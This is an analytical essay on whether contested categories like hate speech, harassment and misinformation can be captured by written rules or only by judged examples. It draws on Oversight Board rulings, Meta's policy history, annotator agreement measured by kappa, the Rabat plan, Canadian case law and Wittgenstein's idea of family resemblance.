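# Hate speech, harassment and misinformation: can contested concepts be defined by rules, or only taught by examples?

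## What is being defined, and how agreement is measured

Governments, online platforms and researchers use the categories of hate speech, harassment and misinformation to identify speech they want to restrict, punish or study. Most developed democracies have laws against hate speech, with the notable exception of the United States, and companies such as Meta enforce rules on all three. People disagree about where each category begins and how to convey it to the moderators, judges, users or computer programs that have to apply it. One way is a definition, a written statement of the conditions under which something falls in the category. Another is a set of judged examples, each with the verdict someone gave on it.

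A post from Germany illustrates the difficulty. Shortly before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, a Facebook page that described itself as opposed to left-leaning groups published an image, apparently AI-generated, of a blonde, blue-eyed woman holding up her hand in front of a stop sign and a German flag. The text told people to stop coming to Germany because the country needed no more "gang rape specialists", and blamed the Green Party's immigration policy. The post also gave, in much smaller type, the address of an article on the German Parliament's website titled "Non-German suspects in gang rapes". A user reported the post as hate speech. Meta left it up, and the case went on appeal to the Oversight Board, which can overturn Meta's decisions on individual posts.

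In the Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), Meta and members of the Board disagreed about how to apply the same written rule. Meta bans the claim that immigrants are sexual predators only where the claim covers more than half of the group, and Meta thought it unclear whether the author meant all migrants, most or some. A majority of the Board overruled Meta because the author had not qualified the claim with "some" or "too many", and because the article's title, read alone, suggested that gang rape suspects are generally foreigners. A minority agreed with Meta. They argued that the author neither stated nor implied that most immigrants are rapists, that the article discussed with some nuance why immigrants may be over-represented in the statistics, and that the subject was a fair one in an election campaign.

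### Four wordings

Meta's hate speech rule is based on the company's one-sentence definition in *Hard Questions*, a 2017 post on Facebook's corporate blog by Richard Allan, then its head of public policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, obliges states to ban a narrower class of speech. The Oversight Board's January 2021 ruling *Myanmar post about Muslims* paraphrases the part on religion. An Oversight Board summary of Meta's Bullying and Harassment standard describes what the company wants to prevent. Meta's *Misinformation* explains why the company has no comparable wording for misinformation.

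| Category | Core wording | What calls for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (Allan) | "anything that directly attacks people" on the ground of race, religion or another protected characteristic | "directly", "attacks" |
| Religious hatred that states must ban (Oversight Board) | "advocacy of religious hatred constituting incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence" | "advocacy", "hatred", "incitement", "hostility" |
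| Harassment (Oversight Board) | "threats and different forms of malicious contact" that keep people from feeling "safe and respected" | "malicious", "safe", "respected" |
| Misinformation (Meta) | none: "there is no way to articulate a comprehensive list of what is prohibited" | what is true, and who could have known it |

Allan conceded that there is no universally accepted answer for when something crosses the line. He gave the example of a slogan urging people to burn flags instead of a three-letter word that is a slur for gay men in American English and means a cigarette in British English. Depending on the speaker and the audience, the slogan could be an attack on gay people, an attempt by gay people to reclaim the slur, a call to protest by burning flags, or advice against smoking. A moderator cannot determine which was meant from a definition that relies on the word "attacks".

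The Myanmar ruling depended on the same word. In October 2020 a user posted photographs of a drowned Syrian toddler to a Burmese discussion group and complained that Muslims had been silent about the treatment of Uyghur Muslims in China while some had killed over cartoons in France. Facebook translated one sentence as a claim that something was wrong with Muslims psychologically, classed it as a generalisation about mental inferiority, and removed the post. The Board's translators gave it as "[t]hose male Muslims have something wrong in their mindset". The Board read the whole post as commentary on inconsistent reactions and restored it. *Facebook Oversight Board 'Bent Over Backwards' to Protect Anti-Muslim Hate* (2021), published on the day of the ruling by the civil rights group Muslim Advocates, called the Board's reasoning "laughable technicalities". Facebook was stricter than the Board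 here, the reverse of the German case, so a general preference for removal on either side does not explain both disagreements.

The harassment wording is hard to apply because it depends on the sender's motive and the target's feelings, which a moderator cannot see. Meta also protects private individuals more than public figures, so someone has to decide which category a person belongs to.

Meta's current policy, *Hateful Conduct*, keeps the core of the 2017 sentence and adds a long list beneath it. "Policy" here means the full set of definitions, exceptions and guidance that a platform applies. Meta's policy bans comparing people to cockroaches, as well as certain stereotypes and slurs, but permits quoting a slur to condemn it if the speaker's intention is clear. Because of the list, reviewers don't have to decide whether "cockroaches" is an attack. The list also raises new questions, such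 as whether a word "inherently" creates an atmosphere of exclusion. The Board split on that question in a Polish case, which it decided together with the German one. The majority held that a Polish word for Black people is a slur, partly because the main Polish dictionaries now mark it as offensive. The minority wanted clearer evidence of the "inherent" effect.

Meta sees misinformation as a different kind of problem from hateful conduct. It says that even people who disagree with its hateful conduct policy can follow it, whereas with misinformation the truth may change from one minute to the next and people believe false things in good faith. The claim about hateful conduct looks too strong after the German case, where a user trying to obey the rule would have had to guess whether Meta's reading or the Board's would prevail. The claim about misinformation is sounder, because judging misinformation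 depends on facts that can change as well as on what the words mean in context, which also matters for hate speech.

### Made by people, and real

All of these categories are socially constructed, meaning that they exist because people recognise and enforce them, just as a banknote is money only as long as people accept it as money. The words and the picture in the German post would exist without any policy, but they count as hate speech only because people define the category and apply it. Those people can also move its boundary. In January 2025 Meta moved accusations of lesser crimes out of the tier of its policy that protects migrants. The Oversight Board noted that, as a result, users may now assert that most migrants are thieves.

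The category is still real. Companies delete posts because of it, and in Germany, as Allan pointed out, a person who publishes incitement to hatred may be visited by the police. The speech it covers also injures people whether or not anyone has defined it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* cites interviews in which targets of such speech described lasting harm.

Some boundaries are better than others. According to the same encyclopedia entry, the legal scholar Robert Post observed that lawmakers can define hate speech by the harm it causes, the kinds of words in it, its bearing on human dignity or the ideas it conveys, and that whoever adopts a definition must justify it by its results. A definition by kinds of words would miss the German post, which contains no slur, and would also catch members of a targeted group who use a slur among themselves. A definition by harm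 would require judging what such posts did to migrants in that election season. A definition by dignity would require judging whether the author denied immigrants their standing as equals. People argue about these results with reasons and evidence. Part of the argument is moral, because calling something hate speech already condemns it.

### The same post under a rule, a standard and an example

A rule ties the verdict to a fact that a reader can check. Under Meta's internal guidance, a post that makes a severe accusation against a group comes down if it refers to more than half of the group, and stays up if that is unclear. Meta applied this rule and left the German post online. The Board's majority thought that the post already broke the rule, and it also asked Meta to reverse the default, so that such posts come down unless the author makes clear, for example by writing "some", that they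 mean fewer than half. The reversed rule is no harder to apply and gives the opposite answer in unclear cases, so clarity does not settle which rule draws the category in the right place. *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle*, Meta's reply to the Board, labels the recommendation "No Further Action".

A standard is looser than a rule because it lists what matters and leaves the judge to weigh it. After applying Meta's policy, the Oversight Board applied a standard from human rights law, which requires a restriction on speech to be necessary, proportionate and the least intrusive means that would work. The majority found removal necessary, citing the coming election, rising crime against migrants in Germany and the cumulative effect of repeating such claims. It thought labels or warning screens would be too weak. The minority answered that the post called only for voting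 and public debate, and that the idea of "cumulative harm" is so elastic that it removes any real test of causation. Both sides accepted that removal had to be necessary and proportionate, but they disagreed about whether it was.

A judged example has no general wording. A trainer shows a new moderator the German post and the verdict "violates the policy", with or without the Board's reasons. Suppose the next post in the queue says that Germany needs no more pickpocketing specialists. This post is hateful too if the first was hateful because it aimed a sarcastic formula at immigrants at large, but not if the first was hateful because of the seriousness of the crime. Meta's policy since January 2025 makes the seriousness of the crime the test, but the moderator cannot tell from the verdict alone which similarity counts. Some judged examples are binding precedents, whose verdicts a decision-maker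 must follow in any new case that he or she accepts as relevantly similar. The Board's majority reasoned from past cases when it compared the Polish post to an earlier ruling on blackface, and it took several lines to explain how the two cases differed.

### Annotators, reference labels and kappa

Researchers who study these categories, and companies that build software to detect them, need many labeled posts. They have several people, called annotators, label each post, for instance as hate speech or not, usually with written instructions. The majority label becomes the reference label, which counts as correct when researchers later score a model or a human judge. A moderator's decision can serve as the reference label instead.

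Annotation instructions often leave the difficult judgements to the annotator. In *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi quote an influential definition of toxic speech as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion". Drawing on earlier annotation studies, they report that annotators disagree even on the sentence "I don't like you". They add that the same utterance can be legally protected, break a platform's rules and carry opposite labels in two datasets without any of the parties being inconsistent.

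A majority vote also discards information. If five annotators split three to two on the German post, the dataset labels it "hate speech", just as it would if all five had flagged it, and a model that agrees with the two counts as wrong. The Oversight Board also decides by majority, but it publishes the minority's reasons. The source of the label matters as much as the vote count. A model that judged the German post acceptable would be correct when scored against Meta's decision but incorrect when scored against the Board's. Berezin and colleagues warn that a high score may mean only that the model has learned which words and topics a particular set of annotators associated with toxicity.

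Researchers can measure agreement between two annotators by counting the share of posts they label the same way. When the category is rare, this share can be high even if the annotators often disagree about which posts belong in it. For example, if each of them flags 10 of 100 posts as hate speech and 5 of those posts are the same, they agree on 90 of the 100 posts, but on only 5 of the 15 that at least one of them flagged.

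| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A does not flag | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 posts, or 90%. But two people who each flagged 10 posts at random would agree on most of them as well. Both would flag a given post with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 82%. Cohen's kappa, which takes its name from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, subtracts this:

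kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. An annotator who never flagged anything would also agree with A on 90% of the posts, but the kappa would be 0. Kappa also depends on how common the category is. If A and B had each flagged 50 posts, 45 of them in common, they would again agree on 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.80. So a kappa from a collection rich in hate speech is not directly comparable with one from ordinary traffic, where hate speech is rare.

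Kappa cannot be used to tell why two people differ, because carelessness, vague instructions and a real difference over what hate speech is all lower it. A high value is also ambiguous. Two moderators who both follow Meta's default would agree with each other about posts like the German one, and so would two who follow the Board's, but the two pairs would contradict each other.

There are four competing views on how to convey such categories. Defenders of written definitions hold that a careful one captures the concept well enough for practical use, especially if it is split into components that a reader can check one at a time. Sceptics hold that no definition can do this, either because the members of the category share only overlapping similarities, which philosophers call family resemblance, or because dispute over how to use the concept properly is part of the concept itself. Advocates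 of judged examples hold that only concrete cases with verdicts convey what the concept means. Their critics reply that every set of examples contains a hidden definition, made up of the choice of cases and judges and the assumptions about what counts as similar.

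## The case for written definitions

In 2008 Facebook's moderators worked from a single page of instructions. It listed things to delete, such as nudity and images of Hitler, and ended with "Take down anything else that makes you feel uncomfortable". Dave Willner, who joined the content team that year and reviewed about 15,000 photos a day, soon found the page too loose. By the time he left in 2013 he had overseen a 15,000-word rulebook. The American investigative newsroom ProPublica reported this in June 2017, in an article based on Facebook's internal training documents.

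Defenders of written definitions think Willner was right to replace the page. They claim that moderators who have a definition do better than moderators who rely on their own discomfort, though they do not claim that a definition will give the correct verdict on every post.

A written definition tells people in advance what they may not say. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, held workshops in 2011 and 2012 at which experts compared national laws on incitement to hatred. According to OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), they concluded that broader definitions of incitement leave more room for arbitrary application. In many countries, the authorities failed to prosecute real incitement while using vague laws to persecute minorities. The UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression has since asked states to "strictly define the terms" of the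 speech they prohibit, in a passage that the Carter Center reproduces.

Definitions should also lead different people to the same verdict on similar posts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labeled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky according to its written policy. Two members of the team judged each post independently, and their agreement was high (kappa = 0.81). But the two were colleagues, and six of the nine labels that Bluesky mainly uses concern sexual or graphic material or self-harm, so strangers judging hate speech might agree much less.

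Finally, other people can check a verdict against a written rule. Leslie Mac, who runs a racial justice service in Michigan, wrote a post telling white people that their silence about public racism is violence, and Facebook locked her account. ProPublica compared the post with the rules and found no apparent violation. Nobody could have shown such a mistake under the 2008 page, because a moderator who removed a post out of discomfort had followed it. Facebook said that it audited every reviewer's work weekly against the rules, yet it restored Mac's account only after a news site wrote about her. At that time it did not publish its detailed rules and usually did not tell users which one they had broken. If only moderators can read a definition, users don't know in advance what it forbids and have little basis for an appeal.

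### Deciding in advance or afterwards

Rules take more work to write than standards but less work to apply. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed when the extra work is worthwhile. On his account, lawmakers who write a rule settle what the law requires before anyone acts, while under a standard a judge settles it afterwards for the case at hand. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Whoever sets the limit has to study roads and accidents first, but drivers and judges can then use the result with almost no effort. Under the standard, each of them has to do some of that thinking again.

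So the number of cases matters a great deal. Suppose that a rule costs W more to write than a standard and saves an amount s every time someone applies it. If both give equally good verdicts, the rule pays once the number of cases, n, is large enough that

n × s > W

Large platforms make far more than enough decisions to justify the time spent writing a rule. Willner told ProPublica that Facebook made many millions of decisions a day. If a rule saves ten seconds on each, it saves almost 2,800 hours of work per million decisions.

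Errors also multiply with volume. If the rule is wrong in one more case per hundred than a moderator's own judgment would be, a million decisions produce 10,000 extra mistakes. High volume therefore favours a rule only if its results are about as good as the judgments it replaces, which sceptics of definitions dispute.

Kaplow's argument favours standards where cases are few and varied, as criminal trials for incitement are. He also treated complexity as a separate choice, since both rules and the considerations a judge weighs under a standard can be simple or complex. A standard can become something like a rule if later courts must follow the first court that decides what it requires.

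### Taking hate speech apart

A one-sentence definition of hate speech such as "anything that directly attacks people" leaves nearly every judgment to the reader. Several researchers have tried to improve on this by splitting the concept into parts that a reader can check one at a time. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022), written by a team from computer science, communication science and criminal law, proposes five questions: which groups can be targets, whether dominant groups count, whether it matters who is speaking, how the text refers to the group, and what the text might lead to. The paper offers no single definition, so someone building a tool for the police and someone running a children's forum would answer the questions differently and each end up with a definition suited to their purpose.

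*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks 20 existing definitions into 14 elements. Thirteen of the definitions come from research and the rest from platforms, official bodies and two chatbots. Four elements form the base of nearly every definition: a form of communication, a target, some hostile content, and a link between the hostility and a characteristic of the target's group. Four more describe the base in greater detail. The other six are optional additions: effects on society, effects on individuals, exceptions, implicit hate, examples and references to law. Only Facebook's definition stated any exceptions.

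| Component | Khurana and colleagues | Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | chosen groups, with a separate choice about dominant ones | a group or an individual |
| Link to the group | a stereotype, group characteristic or slur must appear | "inherent characteristics" ascribed to the group, with an optional list |
| Content | some form of abuse | "malevolent intentions", optionally with a list such as threats and statements of inferiority |
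| Intent | no separate question, though a speaker's purpose in reusing a slur can matter | part of "malevolent intentions" |
| Effect | normally incitement to hate or violence; optionally discrimination or group insult | optional: division, violence, harm to health or safety |
| Exceptions | optional leniency for artists, politicians or members of the group | optional: attacks on personality, ideas or opinions |

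The two schemes disagree on whether to name protected groups. Melis and colleagues advise against using the phrase "protected groups" as the defining feature, because the reader then needs a second definition, which varies with law and culture. They prefer to speak of inherent characteristics that people attribute to a group. But their optional list of such characteristics includes religion and social status, and someone would still have to explain in what sense these are inherent.

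Whether a post counts as hate speech can depend on the optional parts of a definition. Khurana and colleagues wrote out Dutch criminal law as a series of yes-or-no questions, and they quote the post "I'm not sexist but female comedians just are not funny!" The first two answers are yes, because gender is on the list of targets and the post refers to the group explicitly. The post does not obviously incite violence, hatred or discrimination, but it does insult a group. The Dutch version then asks whether the insult concerns race, religion or philosophy of life, sexual orientation or disability. Gender is not on that list, so the post is not hate speech under the Dutch version.

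| Change to the definition | Verdict on the post |
|---|---|
| none (the Dutch version) | not hate speech |
| add gender to the insult clause | hate speech |
| drop the insult clause altogether | not hate speech, and the same insult about religion now passes too |
| count the speaker's position, where the speaker heads a comedians' union | arguably hate speech, as incitement to discrimination |

The last row follows a remark by Khurana and colleagues that the sentence may be fairly harmless from someone with few followers but can damage women's careers when it comes from an influential critic or a union president. They themselves call the omission of gender from the insult clause debatable. The definition does not settle that debate, but people can see which clause is in dispute and argue about it without reopening the rest.

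Having annotators answer the questions separately is also the best response that supporters of written definitions have to the weakness of kappa, which measures how much annotators disagree but not why. A researcher can then see that one annotator decided a post was not hate speech because of its target, and another because the insult seemed too mild. Khurana and colleagues found that existing datasets rarely allow this. Of the 20 English datasets they surveyed, two did not name the target groups, only six specified what kind of reference to the group must appear, and none mentioned the speaker. Defenders of definitions can fairly say that annotators who disagree under such instructions have not yet been given a definition worth testing.

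The 2022 criteria came without an experiment on annotators, so it is unclear whether fuller instructions would make them agree more. The team expects people always to disagree about where to draw the line. Even incitement to violence, a core case, ranges from "Throw tomatoes at them!" to "Gun them down!". They claim that a clear definition confines disagreement to borderline cases. Melis and colleagues tested their definitions on language models rather than people and got mixed results.

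### The Rabat threshold test

The OHCHR workshops ended in Rabat, Morocco, in October 2012, when experts from several legal traditions adopted the Rabat Plan of Action. The plan was meant to help states carry out Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which bans incitement to national, racial or religious hatred. Faith4Rights' *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022), a summary of the plan, first defines the treaty's terms. Hatred and hostility are "intense and irrational emotions of opprobrium, enmity and detestation" towards a group. Advocacy requires an intention to promote hatred publicly. Incitement means statements that create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence.

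A statement amounts to a criminal offence only if it meets all six parts of a threshold test:

1. Context: the social and political situation at the time, which may bear on what the speaker intended and what the speech could cause.
2. Speaker: the speaker's standing with the audience.
3. Intent: negligence and recklessness do not suffice, and neither does merely passing material on.
4. Content and form: how direct and provocative the speech was, its style, and the arguments it used.
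5. Extent: the reach, frequency and medium of the speech, and whether the audience had the means to act on it.
6. Likelihood: a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in inciting action against the group, even if no action followed.

A speaker can be convicted only if every part of the test is met, so the test leaves more speech unpunished, which suits a criminal penalty. It would not apply to the comedians post, because Article 20 does not cover gender. Intent matters more in this test than in either research scheme. Carelessly repeating a slander against a religious group could count as hate speech under the Dutch questions, which cover the text and its likely effect, but a court following the Rabat plan would acquit the speaker.

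The six parts resemble the components that researchers use, but most of them work as standards. "Context" and "speaker" have no thresholds, so a court has to decide how tense a situation must be, or how much standing a speaker must have. Even the firmest part is unsettled, because the definition of incitement requires an "imminent" risk, while the sixth part requires a "reasonable probability" of success. A speech may make violence probable next year without making it imminent. OHCHR acknowledges the need for judgment, calling an independent judiciary vital because courts must take local history and tensions into account.

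It also distinguishes among speech that deserves a criminal penalty, speech that may justify a civil suit, and speech that raises concerns about tolerance but should bring no legal sanction. This matters when comparing definitions across institutions. Deleting a post is a far lighter penalty than convicting its author, so a company's definition may be broader than a court's without either being mistaken.

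### What precision costs

Detailed definitions are long. Majumdar and colleagues counted the words in four platforms' moderation policies, which cover every kind of forbidden content. They counted 3,014 words for Bluesky, 9,412 for X, 10,643 for TikTok and 26,298 for Meta. The Bluesky figure is an approximation because Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow. They instead counted the rules of Hive, a company whose software labels some of Bluesky's content. More than 21,000 of Meta's words are details of enforcement. At 250 words a minute, a new moderator would need about an hour and three quarters to read Meta's policy once, while Facebook's reviewers, according to ProPublica, had seconds for each post.

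Supporters of written definitions reply that a reviewer doesn't need the whole text to judge one post. A reviewer who sees a slur can go to the clause on slurs, and a list of yes-or-no questions shortens the search further. Software can read all 26,000 words for every post, and Majumdar and colleagues found that models flagged posts more accurately when given the enforcement details. These methods help the platform more than the user, who still has to know the rules before writing. But users are even worse off if the published policy is short and moderators apply a longer, unpublished one.

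Longer policies have another drawback, according to *Scope Creep*, a study by the think tank The Future of Free Speech of how eight platforms' hate speech policies have grown. *Scope Creep* found that at Facebook, more detail usually meant broader coverage. The company protected two characteristics in 2005, race and ethnicity, and thirteen by 2023. Its list of forbidden content came to include cursing, harmful stereotypes and Holocaust denial. The trend is real, but it partly reflects how vague the policy was at the start. In 2005 Facebook banned content that was "hateful" or "otherwise objectionable". Those terms have no clear limits, so the later list may only spell out what moderators already deleted. Removal figures also don't show whether the longer policy led to more deletions. Facebook removed fewer than 5 million items for hate speech in a quarter of late 2017, more than 30 million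 in one of early 2021 and a little over 10 million in the last quarter of 2022. The Future of Free Speech acknowledges that these swings do not match the dates when the policy expanded, and Facebook attributed the 2020 rise to better detection software.

### Female drivers, black children, white men

A precise rule can also be wrong. ProPublica reported the best-known case in 2017. On a training slide, Facebook asked its reviewers whether it protected female drivers, black children or white men from hate speech, and the correct answer was white men.

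Facebook's rules protected traits such as race, sex and religion. A group defined by two protected traits was also protected, but a group defined by one protected and one unprotected trait was only a "subset", which users could attack more freely. White men were therefore protected, while Black children and female drivers were subsets, because neither age, at the time, nor driving was a protected trait. Under the same rules, Facebook left up a post in which the congressman Clay Higgins called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims, since being radicalized was not a protected trait. It deleted a post in which the poet and activist Didi Delgado wrote that all white people are racist, and suspended her account for seven days.

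Fortune (2017) wrote that the solution perhaps made more sense as an algorithm than in practice with real people. The law professor Danielle Citron told ProPublica that such colour-blind rules protect the people who least need it. The rule was still consistent in treating like cases alike, but it counted the wrong cases as alike because it ignored how vulnerable a group is. The exception was made because subgroups such as female drivers had not seemed especially sensitive and the default was to allow speech, but the same wording also covered black children.

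Facebook has since changed the rule. According to The Future of Free Speech, it began protecting age in March 2020 and occupation in September 2020, but only when a post pairs either with another protected characteristic. The rule now covers black children and also female comedians, whom the 2017 version would have treated as a subset. A moderator would still have to decide whether "not funny" is a statement of inferiority. Female drivers are presumably covered only if driving is their job. Neither change protects radicalized Muslims. In December 2020 several newspapers reported that Facebook had also begun to prioritize removing anti-Black speech over removing attacks on white people, men and Americans. The Future of Free Speech objected that a minority in one country may be the majority in another, a problem the symmetrical rule had avoided.

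Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, conceded in 2017 that the policies do not always lead to perfect outcomes, and attributed this to a worldwide community with very different ideas of what is acceptable. Willner said more bluntly that "All the rules are mildly upsetting". A stronger defence of written rules is that critics could identify the clause that caused the bad verdicts, and Facebook could amend it without changing the rest. If thousands of reviewers had simply felt more uneasy about insults to white men than about insults to black children, the same pattern would have been much harder to prove or correct. This defence has limits, because the public learned of the clause only when a newsroom obtained internal documents, and Facebook then took almost three years to make the first of the two amendments.

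### Defining the defining words

Every definition contains words that may themselves need defining. Facebook prohibited "attacks" on protected groups from 2012, but first defined an attack in August 2018, as "violent or dehumanizing speech, statements of inferiority, and calls for exclusion or segregation". The documents from 2017 partly explain what "dehumanizing" means. Facebook gave migrants only partial protection, which covered dehumanizing generalisations but not those that were only degrading. The ban applied "when the comparison is in the noun form", so a user could call migrants "filthy" but not "filth", ProPublica reported.

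Any reviewer who knows some grammar can apply that test, but it has very little to do with why such language hurts people. If the chain of definitions stops earlier, at a word such as "rude" or "disrespectful", reviewers have to rely on personal judgment. Berezin and colleagues object to the common definition of toxic speech for this reason, since what counts as rude varies between people, communities and settings. Supporters of written definitions answer that each further definition only has to reduce the number of unclear cases, and that the author can stop when the remaining disagreement is tolerable.

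Canada's courts have tried to define the word "hatred". In *Taylor* (1990), a divided Supreme Court held that the word in human rights law refers to "unusually strong and deep-felt emotions of detestation, calumny and vilification". William Whatcott later distributed flyers against homosexuality in Saskatchewan. A human rights tribunal and a lower court found that the flyers exposed gay people to hatred. The province's Court of Appeal, bound by the same definition, found that they did not.

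In *Saskatchewan (H.R.C.) c. Whatcott* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the 1990 definition, "with some modifications, provides a workable approach". As the Canadian legal magazine LawNow explains, a court must ask whether a reasonable person, aware of the context, would think that the expression exposes the group to hatred. "Hatred" covers only the extremes that the words "detestation" and "vilification" describe, not speech that is merely repugnant or offensive. Unlike the Rabat test, which depends partly on what the speaker meant, this test depends on how a reasonable person would see the expression.

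According to the law firm Fasken (2013), the Court then found that two of the flyers were hate speech because they presented gay people as a menace, as carriers of disease and predators on children, and called for their rights to be reduced. It found that two others, which said that the province's largest gay magazine carried advertisements for "men seeking boys", did not vilify gay people as a group. The distinction is understandable, but a reader given only the words "detestation" and "vilification" might not have predicted it, since both pairs of flyers associated gay men with the abuse of children.

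Supporters of written definitions can point out that the judges were unanimous in 2013, which surprised many legal observers, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *SCC Affirms Constitutionality of Hate Speech Legislation*. The court's membership had changed since 1990, though, so the better wording does not fully explain the agreement. In September 2025 the federal government followed the judges' method when it introduced Bill C-9, which proposed to write a definition of hatred into the Criminal Code. The bill kept "detestation" and "vilification" and added that hatred is stronger than disdain or dislike.

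## Why definitions of contested concepts run out

In *What Is Hate Speech?*, the political theorist Alexander Brown (2017) argues that hatred is not essential to hate speech. He says the things people call hate speech share no single feature that sets them apart, so nobody can write a list of conditions that all of them meet and nothing else does. On his view, defining "hatred", as Canada's courts and government have worked hard to do, would not define hate speech.

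Other philosophers give different reasons why definitions of such concepts fail. Friedrich Waismann and H. L. A. Hart pointed to cases the author of a definition cannot foresee. W. B. Gallie held that disputes about the proper use of some concepts are part of those concepts. John McDowell held that the things an evaluative word applies to may form no pattern that anyone could describe without making the evaluation.

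Writers often conflate these arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Brown's view that "hate speech" has many meanings, and in the next sentence gives a different reason for abandoning the search for one definition, namely that the term is essentially contested. Essential contestedness is Gallie's idea, and Brown expressly distinguishes his own claim from the claim that people disagree about the right definition, which would allow one of them to be right.

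### Games and family resemblance

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) asked what all games have in common, and told his readers to look instead of assuming that there must be something. Many games have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it can neither win nor lose. Chess and tennis both take skill, but of different kinds. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but has little else in common with either. Wittgenstein compared these similarities to those between relatives, who may share a build, a gait or an eye colour without all sharing any one of them. Shawver's commentary, *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, illustrates this with a family of four. Al and Jack have the same eyebrows, Elmer and Bob the same ears, and Al and Bob the same smile. Elmer and Jack share none of these features, but are connected through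 Bob and Al.

People use the word "game" without trouble although nobody has fixed its boundary. Wittgenstein thought we teach it by describing a few games and adding that these "and similar things" are games.

Brown starts from an obvious definition of hate speech: expressive conduct that concerns people identified by a protected characteristic, such as race or religion, and has a close connection with hatred. He then asks what the connection could be. It can't be that audiences hate the speech, because a politician who calls for equal rights in a racist society may be hated for it, while a subtle speech about inherent racial differences may upset hardly anyone. The speaker doesn't have to express hatred either. Brown imagines a preacher outside a gay and lesbian social club who, out of religious conviction, tells people they will go to hell unless they repent. Other speakers feel contempt,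 which Brown distinguishes from hatred because contemptuous speakers think their targets don't merit any strong feeling. Still others act out of fear, envy or a wish for attention.

These cases count against hatred as a condition only if readers share Brown's judgment that they are hate speech. He admits that people may be reluctant to apply the term to one of them, in which a scientist publishes findings about race and IQ. The cases also don't count against the other two parts of the definition, since every one of them is expressive and concerns a group. Instances of hate speech therefore seem to have more in common than games do. The definition's weak point is which groups count. Lists of protected characteristics give examples without explaining what unites them. Brown points out that it doesn't help to define them as the characteristics the law protects, because then nobody could sensibly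 say that the law ought to protect one more group from hate speech.

### Lists joined by "or"

A defender of definitions can answer that a concept that covers a family of cases only needs a longer definition. Jade is either of two minerals, nephrite or jadeite, and a definition that names both works. The philosopher Susan Brison's definition of hate speech, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, has a similar form. The speech must vilify people on the basis of characteristics such as race, sex or religion, and it must also either vilify someone face to face, create a hostile or intimidating environment, or amount to a kind of group libel.

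The encyclopedia's first example is the slogan "Arabs out of France", which may count as hate speech because it creates an intimidating environment. Its second example, "Only French Nationals should occupy France", has roughly the same content in milder words. Many people would find the second statement odious, and many would not. Brison's list contains a clause on intimidation, but readers who disagree about the statement will also disagree about whether it intimidates anyone.

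Wittgenstein thought that defining a concept by a list of alternative features was only "playing with words". He compared it to claiming that something runs through a whole thread, namely the overlapping of its fibres. This objection is fair to someone who wants the essence of games, but less fair to a moderator, who needs a list that gives the right verdicts and may not care about essences.

A better objection, from Brown, is that the lists never stay complete. The legal scholar Mari Matsuda, whose 1989 article helped to establish the term, began with racist examples and added speech against gay men and lesbians because she thought it similar. People have since applied the term to much that neither list would cover. An author can always add a new item, but must first see that it belongs, and can't learn that from the list. According to Brown, people see it by comparing the new case with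 standard examples that almost everyone accepts. He and Adriana Sinclair later turned this idea into a test.

Brown's argument is about the ordinary concept of hate speech, and he does not extend it to every law. He thinks specific legal concepts, such as incitement to hatred, need narrow definitions because prosecutors and juries have to check each element of an offence. He also thinks people are more likely to agree on these definitions than on one of hate speech in general. Wittgenstein likewise wrote that we can draw a boundary "for a special purpose".

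Harassment fits the idea of family resemblance better than hate speech does. It often consists of repeated contact, but a single death threat can be enough. It often comes from someone the target knows, such as a former partner or a manager, but strangers harass people too. All harassment is unwelcome, but so are a debt collector's reminders and a reporter's questions to a minister.

Misinformation is false or at least misleading, which seems to give it the common feature that the others lack, but someone has to decide what a statement claims before judging it false. Brown discusses a 1995 newspaper column in which the British broadcaster Robert Kilroy-Silk wrote that "Muslims everywhere behave with equal savagery" and listed acts of cruelty. If he meant all Muslims, the claim is plainly false. If he meant that at least one Muslim somewhere had done each of these things, it may be true. If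 he meant that such acts are more common among Muslims, some statistics might support him, and if he meant that they define a true Muslim, no evidence could settle it. Meta and the Oversight Board had the same difficulty with the German post.

### Vehicles in the park

A definition can settle every case its author has met and still fail to settle a new one. Waismann, an Austrian philosopher who had worked with Wittgenstein, called this possibility "open texture" in a 1945 paper. He was arguing against the doctrine that a statement about the world has meaning only if observation could verify it conclusively. Margalit's *Open Texture* summarises his argument as being that no set of rules can determine how an empirical term applies in all possible situations, because we cannot imagine them all.

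One of Waismann's examples was a substance that passes every known test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. The existing definition doesn't determine whether the substance is gold, because nobody has ever had to decide. Waismann distinguished this from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people use it inconsistently, and more accurate rules could fix that. People may use "gold" with perfect consistency and still leave gaps in its definition that they haven't noticed.

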